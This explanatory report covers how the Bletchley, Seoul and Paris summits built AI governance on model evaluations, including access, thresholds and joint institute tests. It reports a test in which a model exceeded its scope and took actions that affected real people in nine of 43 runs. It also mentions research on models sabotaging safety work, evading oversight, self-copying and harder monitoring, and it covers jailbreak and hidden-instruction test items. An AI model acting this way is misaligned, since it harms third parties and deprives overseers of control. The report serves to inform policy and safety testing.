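# How the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris AI summits built governance on model evaluations

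## Model evaluations and the Bletchley plan to test AI before release

Governments and AI companies met at three international summits on artificial intelligence between 2023 and 2025. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, and France held the third in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. Model evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do, were central to the first two summits. The tests were meant for "frontier AI", general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones available at the time. Governments hoped that testing these models before release, known as pre-deployment testing, would show what they were capable of.

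In 2026, for example, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Claude Mythos 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, with a "capture the flag" exercise, a standard format in computer security. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data, the flag, from a simulated network. The testers switched off the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, because testers learn little about a model's hacking ability if it refuses to hack. The exercise was meant to measure capability, but it also produced unplanned evidence about the model's tendencies. The testers had left internet access on, and in nine of 43 runs Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

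An evaluation only produces a measurement. An auditor checks a company's records or conduct against an existing standard and gives an opinion on whether they conform. A licence is legal permission to carry on an activity, and the authority that grants it can usually revoke it. Under product approval, as with new medicines, the maker must satisfy a regulator before selling the product. A legislature could build audits, licences or product approval on top of evaluations, but the summits did not. Most AI safety institutes, the government-backed technical bodies that evaluate advanced AI, have no power to block a release.

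How, then, could a measurement govern anything? No summit text sets out the whole argument. Reconstructed from what the participants asked for, it has five steps:

1. Testers outside the company get access to the model in time.
2. Someone fixes a line in advance, a level of risk or capability that the developer must not pass without reducing the danger.
3. Testers in different countries measure in ways that let them compare results.
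4. The tests pick up real danger, and a reassuring result means that the danger is absent.
5. A bad result changes what the developer does.

Access comes first because outsiders cannot measure anything without it. The following sections cover thresholds, comparability, validity and consequences. Testing a model after release still has some use if the developer runs it on its own computers, because the developer can then add safeguards or withdraw the model. But if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, it cannot recall them once people have downloaded them.

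### What the participants agreed at Bletchley

The summit produced two texts that are easy to confuse. The better known is the Bletchley Declaration of 1 November. According to *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a report by ministers to the UK Parliament, 28 governments signed it, including the United States and China. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, emphasized the participation of both countries in his closing address. The signatories agreed on a common description of the risks of frontier AI and committed to building shared evidence about them, but they did not set up a testing scheme.

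A smaller session the next day, held without China, discussed testing. It produced a chair's statement, in which the host records what a meeting concluded. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants as leaders from ten countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States and the United Kingdom) and the European Union. The companies it lists, none of them Chinese, are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

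These participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating to test the next generation of models against national security, safety and societal risks. They acknowledged that new models should be rigorously assessed before and after deployment. Developers accepted a responsibility to devise and conduct safety tests. Governments recognised an "increasing role" in seeing that models are evaluated externally, by someone other than the developer.

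The undertakings that follow are mostly about governments, and they promise little because they are worded as plans. Governments "plan, depending on their circumstances", to invest in public testing capability. They "will plan to collaborate" with each other and to share results where they can do so safely. They will also plan to work towards common methods and, "in due course", common standards.

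The companies promised less, and the statement does not commit any of them to giving testers access to a model. It sets no notice period before release, does not describe the version that testers would receive, and does not say what happens if they find something alarming. Yet the plan depended on access, because the first milestone that the statement sets for Britain's new institute is to be ready to assess the next generation of models, including those due for deployment in 2024.

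The role that governments took on covers frontier models "developed within their countries", a detail that became important later. For most of the companies on the list, that country is the United States. Governments elsewhere keep their responsibility to protect their own citizens and can hope to see evaluation results for models that companies will deploy on their territory, but they have no stated claim to the models themselves. Read literally, the statement left Britain, which had convened the summit, in a rather weak position to ask for American models.

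In his closing address, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) announced something firmer, a "landmark agreement" under which governments and companies would "work together on testing the safety of new AI models" before release. He also welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access" that Britain already had. In the UK government's press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, he called the agreement "historic" and argued that companies should not be left to "mark their own homework". A week later ministers went further, telling the UK Parliament of "commitments from companies in attendance" to work with the new institute to allow pre-deployment testing.

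The companies' published remarks from the day do not support the government's claim that they made that commitment. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* collects remarks from the heads or senior executives of Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All of them welcome the institute and most look forward to working with it, but none mentions giving it a model before release. But ministers made their claim in Parliament, and no company seems to have corrected them in public. The most likely explanation is an oral understanding whose details nobody published and perhaps nobody settled. If so, critics who later accused companies of breaking a Bletchley promise were relying on the government's description of that promise, because the statement contains no such clause.

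Bracknell News reported at the time that the agreement was voluntary. Sunak thought binding requirements would probably become necessary, but he wanted to move quickly without waiting for laws. Speed is the best argument for this approach. The alternative in November 2023 was a bill that might have taken years to pass, and the technology would have changed by then.

### The two institutes and their first models

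The British government had some access to models before the summit. In June 2023 Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to their models for research and safety purposes. This access went to the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team that had spent four months learning to evaluate such models by the time the summit opened. On 2 November the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute and kept its chair, Ian Hogarth, in charge. The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute the same week, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce. The British body became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June.

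In February 2024, Britain's AISI wrote in the summary of its third progress report that it had begun pre-deployment testing of advanced systems. But two months later, Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only leading developer that had given the institute access before release. Four people close to the matter said that OpenAI and Meta, which were both about to release new models, had given none. Anthropic had not yet given access either, and its co-founder Jack Clark told Politico that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

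According to second-hand accounts, unnamed people at the institute, and at either OpenAI or Anthropic, called the article badly wrong. They said that DeepMind was not the only lab sharing models, but that secrecy about unreleased products prevented them from saying more. Outsiders could not check either version, and the institute's own announcement fits both, since a single model from one developer would have been enough to begin testing. Whoever was right, this secrecy is a weakness in the arrangement, because if testers cannot say which models they have received, nobody else can tell whether companies are cooperating.

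Politico's article also reported a serious objection to the British plan from Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister. He said that companies could not be "jumping through hoops" in every jurisdiction, and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. A developer with a release date does have a problem if a dozen governments each want several weeks with the model. The Bletchley statement outlines an answer, in which the developer's home government ensures that testing happens and shares the results. But this works only if other governments trust its tests and receive the findings.

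In August 2024, the American institute announced written agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their models, as MeriTalk recounts. AISI and the American institute then published joint pre-deployment evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and OpenAI's o1 in December. These were the first prominent public examples of the pre-release government testing Sunak had described. They came about a year after Bletchley, and both involved companies named in the statement.

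The next dispute concerned Google, which had come out best in Politico's account. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without details of its safety testing. On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI UK published an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians from several parties accused Google DeepMind of violating international pledges on safe development. The signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and the digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron. Google told TIME that it had shared the model with the UK institute and a group of outside experts, but that the institute had received it only after release.

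Whether Google broke its word depends on which account of Bletchley one uses. It is hard to find a breach of the chair's statement, which obliges no company to deliver a model at any particular time, but providing a model after launch plainly fell short of what ministers told Parliament. By 2025 Google had also signed a separate set of company commitments in Seoul, with different wording, which the next section examines. Google took five months after the release to confirm publicly that the institute had not seen the model first. In December 2025 Google DeepMind and the institute signed a new memorandum of understanding on research.

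### Access in 2026

In 2026 the arrangements became more numerous and more formal. That spring, Anthropic gave Britain's AISI pre-release snapshots of two models, Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. AISI used them to test whether a model working inside an AI company would sabotage safety research it had been told to help with. On 5 May AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft to evaluate high-risk capabilities and test safeguards.

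On the same day, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its existing partnerships to match the Trump administration's priorities. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives an idea of what serious access involves. Government evaluators can test models before and after public release, and developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Testing can take place in classified settings, with staff from across the government. These are voluntary agreements between a named agency and named companies, much closer to what Sunak had described than anything in the Bletchley statement.

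NIST reported that the American institute had done more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* refers to research on more than 30 frontier systems over two years. These totals show that testing is routine, but they are less useful for judging access. Neither is compared with the number of frontier models that companies released in the period, and the British figure does not separate tests before release from tests after it.

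Models with published weights are another gap in the testing plan. In July 2026 AISI reported that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. Both models come from Chinese developers, which had no part in the Bletchley testing plan. Testers can download such models without permission, but so can everyone else at the same time. On these figures, early access to a closed American model gives governments perhaps half a year's warning before a model with comparable cyber skill is freely available.

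Until the summer of 2026, companies and institutes had mostly arranged access between themselves. In June, the US government temporarily barred foreign users from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 out of concern that people could get around the models' safeguards. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that by July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

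This affected British testers in September. On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organisations only, and did not submit it to the UK institute. According to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute continued to work closely with industry, "including Anthropic". The institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the week of its release. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that the institute would not get these three models.

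The cause, which emerged two days later, was a White House request that both companies keep new models from the UK institute until American agencies had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director and notes that a British official confirmed it. A senior American official explained that the government wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models, and that the developers were "American companies".

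There is a case for the American position, because a model that is very good at finding security flaws is useful to attackers as well as defenders, and a government might reasonably want to patch its own networks before sharing the model, even with an ally. The request also fits the part of the Bletchley statement that gave the country of development the leading role in external evaluation. It fits poorly with the rest of the plan, in which governments would work together and share what they found. As a result, a model could reach customers before Britain's institute had seen it, and the institute had no legal right to insist on seeing it first.

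The standoff was short. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request, so developers could again give Britain early access. Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately commented when Reuters asked, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, is better evidence that access had resumed. It draws on the institute's pre-deployment testing and covers models including Claude Mythos 5.2, the successor to the model that Anthropic had withheld three months earlier. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, the institute had worked on a pre-release version with the safeguards turned off.

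## Risk thresholds in the Seoul company commitments

Access lets testers evaluate a model, but someone also has to decide which results are too dangerous. A risk threshold is the point, set in advance, at which a result counts as too dangerous. Setting it early matters because a company that waits until it has a finished model and a launch date will find it much easier to call the result acceptable.

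The term "risk threshold" covers two different things. A capability threshold describes what a model can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a comparison of company policies by a nonprofit that tests frontier models, quotes one of OpenAI's. Under it, a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. A risk threshold in the strict sense describes how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. In an invented example, a company might accept at most a one-in-100,000 chance per year that its model contributes to an attack that kills a thousand people.

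Testers can check a capability threshold fairly directly. To check a risk threshold, they would also need to know how many people might misuse the model, what those people could do without it, and how well the safeguards hold. Nobody has good figures for most of this. But a capability threshold is only useful as a stand-in for risk, and if a company never states how much harm it would accept, outsiders cannot tell whether it set the threshold at the right level. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study from the research group SaferAI, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) therefore recommend using both kinds of threshold. The company would first state the most risk it will tolerate, then use that limit to derive a measurable capability level and a standard that its safeguards must meet once a model reaches that level.

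The Seoul company commitments allow either kind of threshold, as long as it is possible to assess whether a model has passed it.

### What the companies promised

On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists Zhipu.ai, from China, which had no company in the Bletchley testing session. Four more companies, two of them Chinese, joined on 7 February 2025 (MLex, 2025). Under the voluntary commitments, each company undertook to publish a safety framework, a document setting out its thresholds, tests and responses for severe risks, in time for the Paris summit in February 2025.

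AGORA's archive copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has eight numbered paragraphs, and the first four set out how the risk thresholds work. The company starts by assessing its model's risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It should also consider evaluations by outsiders, including its home government, again "as appropriate".

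Next, the company sets thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without mitigation. It has to explain how it chose them, give examples, and monitor how close its models are to reaching them. "Trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", should have some input, but the company makes the final decision. It then describes the mitigations that will keep risks within the thresholds, such as changing how the model behaves or protecting unreleased weights from theft.

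The company also describes what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. It may continue developing or deploying the model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no mitigation can achieve that, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This is the firmest promise in the text, and much firmer than anything companies accepted in the Bletchley testing statement, but the company itself decides whether the condition for it has been met.

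The other four paragraphs deal mostly with accountability and openness. Companies agree to publish how they carry out the commitments, unless doing so would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. They also agree to share further detail with governments "as appropriate", and to explain how, "if at all", outsiders help assess risks and check that the company follows its own framework. On a literal reading, a company could meet that last commitment by stating that no outsiders are involved.

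The phrase "as appropriate" appears four times in the commitments. There are innocent reasons for this, such as that some signatories' home governments probably had no body able to test a frontier model in 2024. But the text doesn't specify who decides what is appropriate, so the decision is left to the company. Another clause allows companies' approaches to "evolve" because the science is unsettled, provided they publish the changes and their reasons.

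### The thresholds that governments planned to propose

On 22 May, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union adopted the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024, full text in "The World and Japan" Database), which names two kinds of severe risk. One is that a model could "meaningfully assist" non-state actors in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. The other is that a model could evade human oversight, for example by getting round its safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. China took part in the discussions but did not sign the statement.

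The ministers planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* describes this more boldly, as countries "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". In the same press release, Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, said that companies would establish the thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, while countries would set the thresholds "where risks become severe".

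The countries do not appear to have delivered joint threshold proposals before Paris, and the laws that followed in California and the EU still leave each company to define its own thresholds. This also left the company commitments incomplete, because companies were supposed to align their thresholds with relevant international agreements. The existing treaties banning chemical and biological weapons do not specify how much help from an AI model is too much.

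### Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons

Without shared thresholds, the companies have used their own. Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the very specialised expertise that a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon.

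Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published with the model in September, treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Anthropic still released it, with the same expanded biological safeguards that it had applied to the earlier models Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. This is consistent with the Seoul scheme, in which reaching a threshold usually means that a company must add protection, and only rarely that it must stop.

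The company still decides how much protection is enough. In August 2026 Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards to block about 85% fewer biology requests, because they were stopping too many harmless ones. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the safeguards still blocked work such as virology and toxicology that could serve both medicine and weapons.

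The judgement on the higher threshold, CB-2, was harder. For Claude Mythos 5.2, which came out in November, Anthropic had people work with the model on demanding scientific problems, one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another on rare earths. Most participants, 13 of 16 in the first and 14 of 16 in the second, thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for those made with Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was repeatedly wrong about which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. It was good at reviewing literature and running analyses, but much weaker at the expert judgement that CB-2 concerns.

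Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, and released the model in two forms, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards. Organisations doing biomedical or security research can apply for Mythos 5.2, which runs on the same model with fewer safeguards.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but complained that outsiders could not tell what score would have changed it. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic gathers a lot of data "and then we vibe". This seems a fair description of the weak point, because the threshold is stated in words and Anthropic has not published a rule that connects it to the numerical results. Such a rule might not be possible yet. Without one, however, a company that wanted a convenient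 answer could easily reach it, and a company acting in good faith would have trouble proving it.

Outside checks could help, but they have been limited for this threshold. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), a critique of the decision on the previous model, also agrees with Anthropic's conclusion. However, the review found that the case rested on subjective grading by possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of them for chemical weapons. It also said one automated test probably understated the model's ability, because it estimated that human participants had two to ten times the model's resources. It found no sign that Anthropic had asked any third party to check the result. METR (2026) examined Opus 5.5 before release, with ten business days of access, but it looked at whether the model could speed up AI research and did not set out to verify compliance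 with any of Anthropic's thresholds.

Anthropic has also reworded CB-2 itself. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a tracker of company terms, records the change. The earlier wording covered assistance to moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Since May 2026, a model meets the threshold only if it can substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification, which is possible, since almost any capable model "assists" an expert team in some sense and the old wording gave little idea of how much assistance counted. But the new test looks harder to meet, and a threshold offers less protection if the company that set it can change it as models get closer to meeting it.

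### Who published a framework, and how good they were

At least eight of the first 16 signatories had published a framework in some form by the deadline. METR's February 2025 list names Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. By December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed ten of the original 16 and two of the four later signatories. So at most two of the original companies published late, and the main problem was that others did not publish at all.

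| Status in December 2025 | First 16 signatories | Joined in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Published a safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Published a related document only | IBM, Samsung Electronics | |
| Published neither | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai | 01.ai, MiniMax |

Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no published framework in mid-2026, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale AI risks, commissions the index's grades from outside experts.

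Publishing something was easier than fulfilling the whole pledge. A few days after the Paris summit, the Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, checked the first 16 signatories against every component of the pledge and found that ten had fallen short. These included Meta and xAI, which are both on METR's list. The group gave six companies an F and its highest grade, a B-, to Anthropic.

The frameworks' contents vary a good deal. METR found that of the 12 that existed in December 2025, nine had capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. Cohere's published framework had none of the three.

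Stelling and colleagues scored the same 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. These are harsh standards for a young field, and the study judged written commitments, which may be better or worse than what a company does. It is fairer to compare the companies with each other. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have done far better without developing new practices.

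The same study found that every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The frameworks tend to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The companies mostly set capability thresholds and left out the risk thresholds that would justify them.

The Future of Life Institute's panel rated the leading companies' frameworks more favorably in July 2026, giving Anthropic's a B-, OpenAI's a C+, Google DeepMind's a C and Meta's a C-. Reviewers still objected that thresholds were rarely quantitative, that OpenAI's leadership could override its safety advisers, and that it was unclear who at Google DeepMind had the authority to make safety decisions.

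### Companies that loosened their promises

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, was the template for the others. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, explains that the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic dropped that pledge in a new version of the policy on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead". Four further versions followed the same year, according to METR's *Published company policies*.

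A serious argument for the change is that if the most careful developer stops and the others continue, less careful companies will take the lead, and the world may be no safer. The new policy also added regular risk reports and a procedure for external review. But the point of a threshold was that the company would not have to weigh such considerations once it had a valuable model. If each company's promise to stop depends on what its rivals do, each can wait for another to stop first.

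The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or voided their pledges to pause. OpenAI's revised framework, for example, lets the company adjust its requirements according to what competitors do. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

It is unclear whether any of this breaks the Seoul commitments. Companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the threshold, and the promise has no exception for competition. But the promise is in paragraph IV, and the clause about evolving approaches covers everything "detailed in paragraphs I-VIII". A company that publishes its reasons, as Anthropic did, can argue that it followed the procedure. The better reading is probably that the clause lets companies change how they manage severe risks, but that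 a conditional pause does not fulfil what they promised. The commitments do not give anyone the job of deciding the question.

### From pledge to law

One objection to the commitments is that companies set their own limits, test against them, and change them when they become inconvenient. Supporters expected law to deal with this later. In the UK government's announcement, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments but said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, argued they helped "lay the foundation for concrete domestic regulation".

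Some of that regulation now exists. California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in 2025, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes, among other things, how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, sets stricter requirements for the thresholds themselves. In the passages that METR reproduces, signatories must define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. That last requirement stops a company from running out of thresholds as its models improve.

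Both texts closely follow the pattern of the Seoul commitments, and GovAI describes company frameworks as a foundation for them and for New York's RAISE Act. The summit's own influence is harder to judge, because Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks in 2023 and legislators could have copied those without it. The summit probably contributed by turning the practice of a few companies into a commitment by 20, which made it difficult for the industry to call a legal duty unreasonable.

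The law also answers only part of the objection, because the developer still chooses the thresholds. Under SB 53 a developer can face a fine of up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. This penalty also gives companies a reason to write vague rules, and the EU's insistence on measurable tiers is a better safeguard against that. The Future of Life Institute found that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached, but some of these still lacked quantitative thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

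## The network of AI safety institutes and its joint tests

A threshold is not much use if two competent teams test the same model and get different scores. The problem is worse between countries. If Japan wants to rely on a British test, it needs to know whether its own testers would have found roughly the same thing and, if not, why. Evaluations are comparable when differences between results come from the models rather than from how each team measured them.

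Many choices besides the model affect a score. Testers write the prompt and decide whether to include worked examples or tell the model to reason step by step. They set the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, and limit the number of tokens (short pieces of text) the model may produce. A model that runs out of tokens halfway through a sum will get it wrong even if its method is right. A clumsy translation can make a dangerous request meaningless. In large tests, another language model, called an LLM judge, often scores the answers.

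Testing every model with identical settings can be unfair, because wording that suits one model can suit another badly. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of government testing institutes, separates the scoring of answers from their generation. Scoring should always be the same, while generation depends on what the testers want to know. They should keep the prompt constant if they are comparing how it works on different models, but they may have to adapt it if they want to know what a model can do at its best, which is usually the question with dangerous capabilities.

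### From Seoul to San Francisco

The plan for such a network dates from the Seoul summit, where leaders from ten countries and the European Union adopted the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) on 21 May 2024. They stated a "shared ambition" to form an international network and agreed to take steps towards a common scientific understanding, "endeavouring to promote complementarity and interoperability" in their technical methods. This means the institutes' tests should be compatible, so that one institute could use another's results. The steps "may include" sharing information about models and building evaluations together.

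Germany and Italy signed the statement but did not become founding members, while Kenya became one without having signed. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, made the practical case for the project. It argued that governments could agree on how to measure safety and still set different limits, as they do for cars and aircraft. Without shared measures, a company might have to prove that its product was safe by ten different metrics in ten jurisdictions. Meta's Nick Clegg had made much the same complaint about testing that spring. CSIS also saw an advantage for the United States, since the network's practices would mostly affect American companies.

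The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, which took the first chair. According to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, they agreed on four priorities:

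- research on AI safety
- best practices for testing models
- common approaches to matters such as interpreting test results
- global inclusion and information sharing

The members described the Network as a "forum". They agreed that risk assessments should be reproducible, among other things, but the announcement did not oblige them to accept each other's findings.

### The pilot on Llama 3.1

The members had a first joint test to discuss at the launch. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had already released with open weights. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* compares their results on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer. The reading test is scored with F1,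 which combines how much of the model's answer is correct with how much of the correct answer it includes.

| Institute | Maths (%) | Reading (F1) | Prompts for the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 | No examples, basic instructions |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions |

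On the maths test, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and let it reason step by step, and the Americans and Singaporeans used the same examples. Their scores still differed by more than six points. The teams shared their code, read through the model's answers together, and traced the differences to token limits and to how their software extracted the final answer. Singapore's score then rose to within a fraction of a point of the American one.

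The gap in reading scores was harder to remove because no team had made a mistake. The American team had spent extra time improving its prompts, and the others had not. Its score shows what the model can do with skilled prompting, while the British score is closer to what it does with a plain request. If a government had set a limit of 80 on this test, the model would have exceeded it in the American team's test but not in the British team's. The Network responded by reporting a range of scores for different prompting methods, which is honest but would leave a regulator to decide which score to use.

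The American institute ran a third test in 14 languages. Llama did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. However, the testers gave it examples of reasoning in English even when the question was in another language, so the test itself may have caused some of the difference.

### Testing safeguards in ten languages

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the next exercise, which looked at language more closely and was published on 10 February 2025, as the Paris summit opened. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Network tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts covering five kinds of harm: privacy violations, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property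 breaches, and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. Singapore ran the models. An LLM judge and then human reviewers marked each response as acceptable or not, and the human verdict counted where they disagreed.

On average, reviewers accepted 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's. Averaged across harms, every language came within about 10 to 15% of the English result. But in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable responses to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts. English did worse than other languages on privacy.

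The judge's reliability also varied by language. It disagreed with reviewers on 18.9% of Japanese responses and 15.0% of Telugu ones, and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages. In the most common kind of disagreement, the model had given a warning followed by harmful information, and the judge had passed the response because of the warning. In one case, a user asked about running a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The model explained what the test would need and recommended consulting a lawyer. The judge passed this response, but the human reviewer thought that so much detail amounted to encouragement.

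Reviewers could reasonably disagree about verdicts, and they sometimes changed their own on a second reading. Differences in culture and law made judging even harder. Canada's reviewers judged the Cantonese responses from the perspective of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where some requests intended to be malicious were not. Even a faithful translation can therefore change what a test measures.

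The exercise also had a cybersecurity strand, in which Britain ran Mistral Large on a public set of hacking tasks called Cybench and on a much larger French test. Japan and South Korea supplied translations. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that agreeing on the prompts beforehand saved time that the pilot had spent reconciling results.

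### Testing agents

In July 2025 the Network published an exercise on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in steps using tools such as a file reader or a web browser. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results without naming the models. In the strand on data leakage and fraud, led by Singapore, two agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, while others were innocent but contained a trap, such as a hostile instruction hidden in a file the agent had to read, or a password among the messages a user wanted to post.

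One agent passed between 33% and 57% of its tasks depending on the language, with a mean of 46%. The other passed between 14% and 35%, with a mean of 23%. An agent could fail by behaving dangerously, but also by refusing a harmless request or, on some tasks, by being unable to work the tools. In English, agents failed about 30% of harmless tasks for such practical reasons. The pass rate therefore reflects both safety and competence, and a more capable agent could score higher without being more cautious. Each result comes from a single run.

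Two LLM judges scored the agents alongside human reviewers. The Network measured how well the judges did by their discrepancy rate, the share of tasks on which the judge and the human disagreed about whether the agent passed. The rate excludes tasks that the human could not label as a pass or a fail.

Suppose there are 25 tasks and the reviewer cannot label five of them. Of the remaining 20, the reviewer passes eight and the judge passes the same eight plus four more. They disagree on four of the 20 tasks, a discrepancy rate of 20%, and the judge's pass rate is 60% compared with the reviewer's 40%. If the judge had instead passed two tasks that the reviewer failed and failed two that the reviewer passed, the discrepancy rate would still be 20% but the pass rates would match. Testers therefore need to know whether the judge tends to be more lenient or stricter than the reviewer, as well as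 how often the two disagree.

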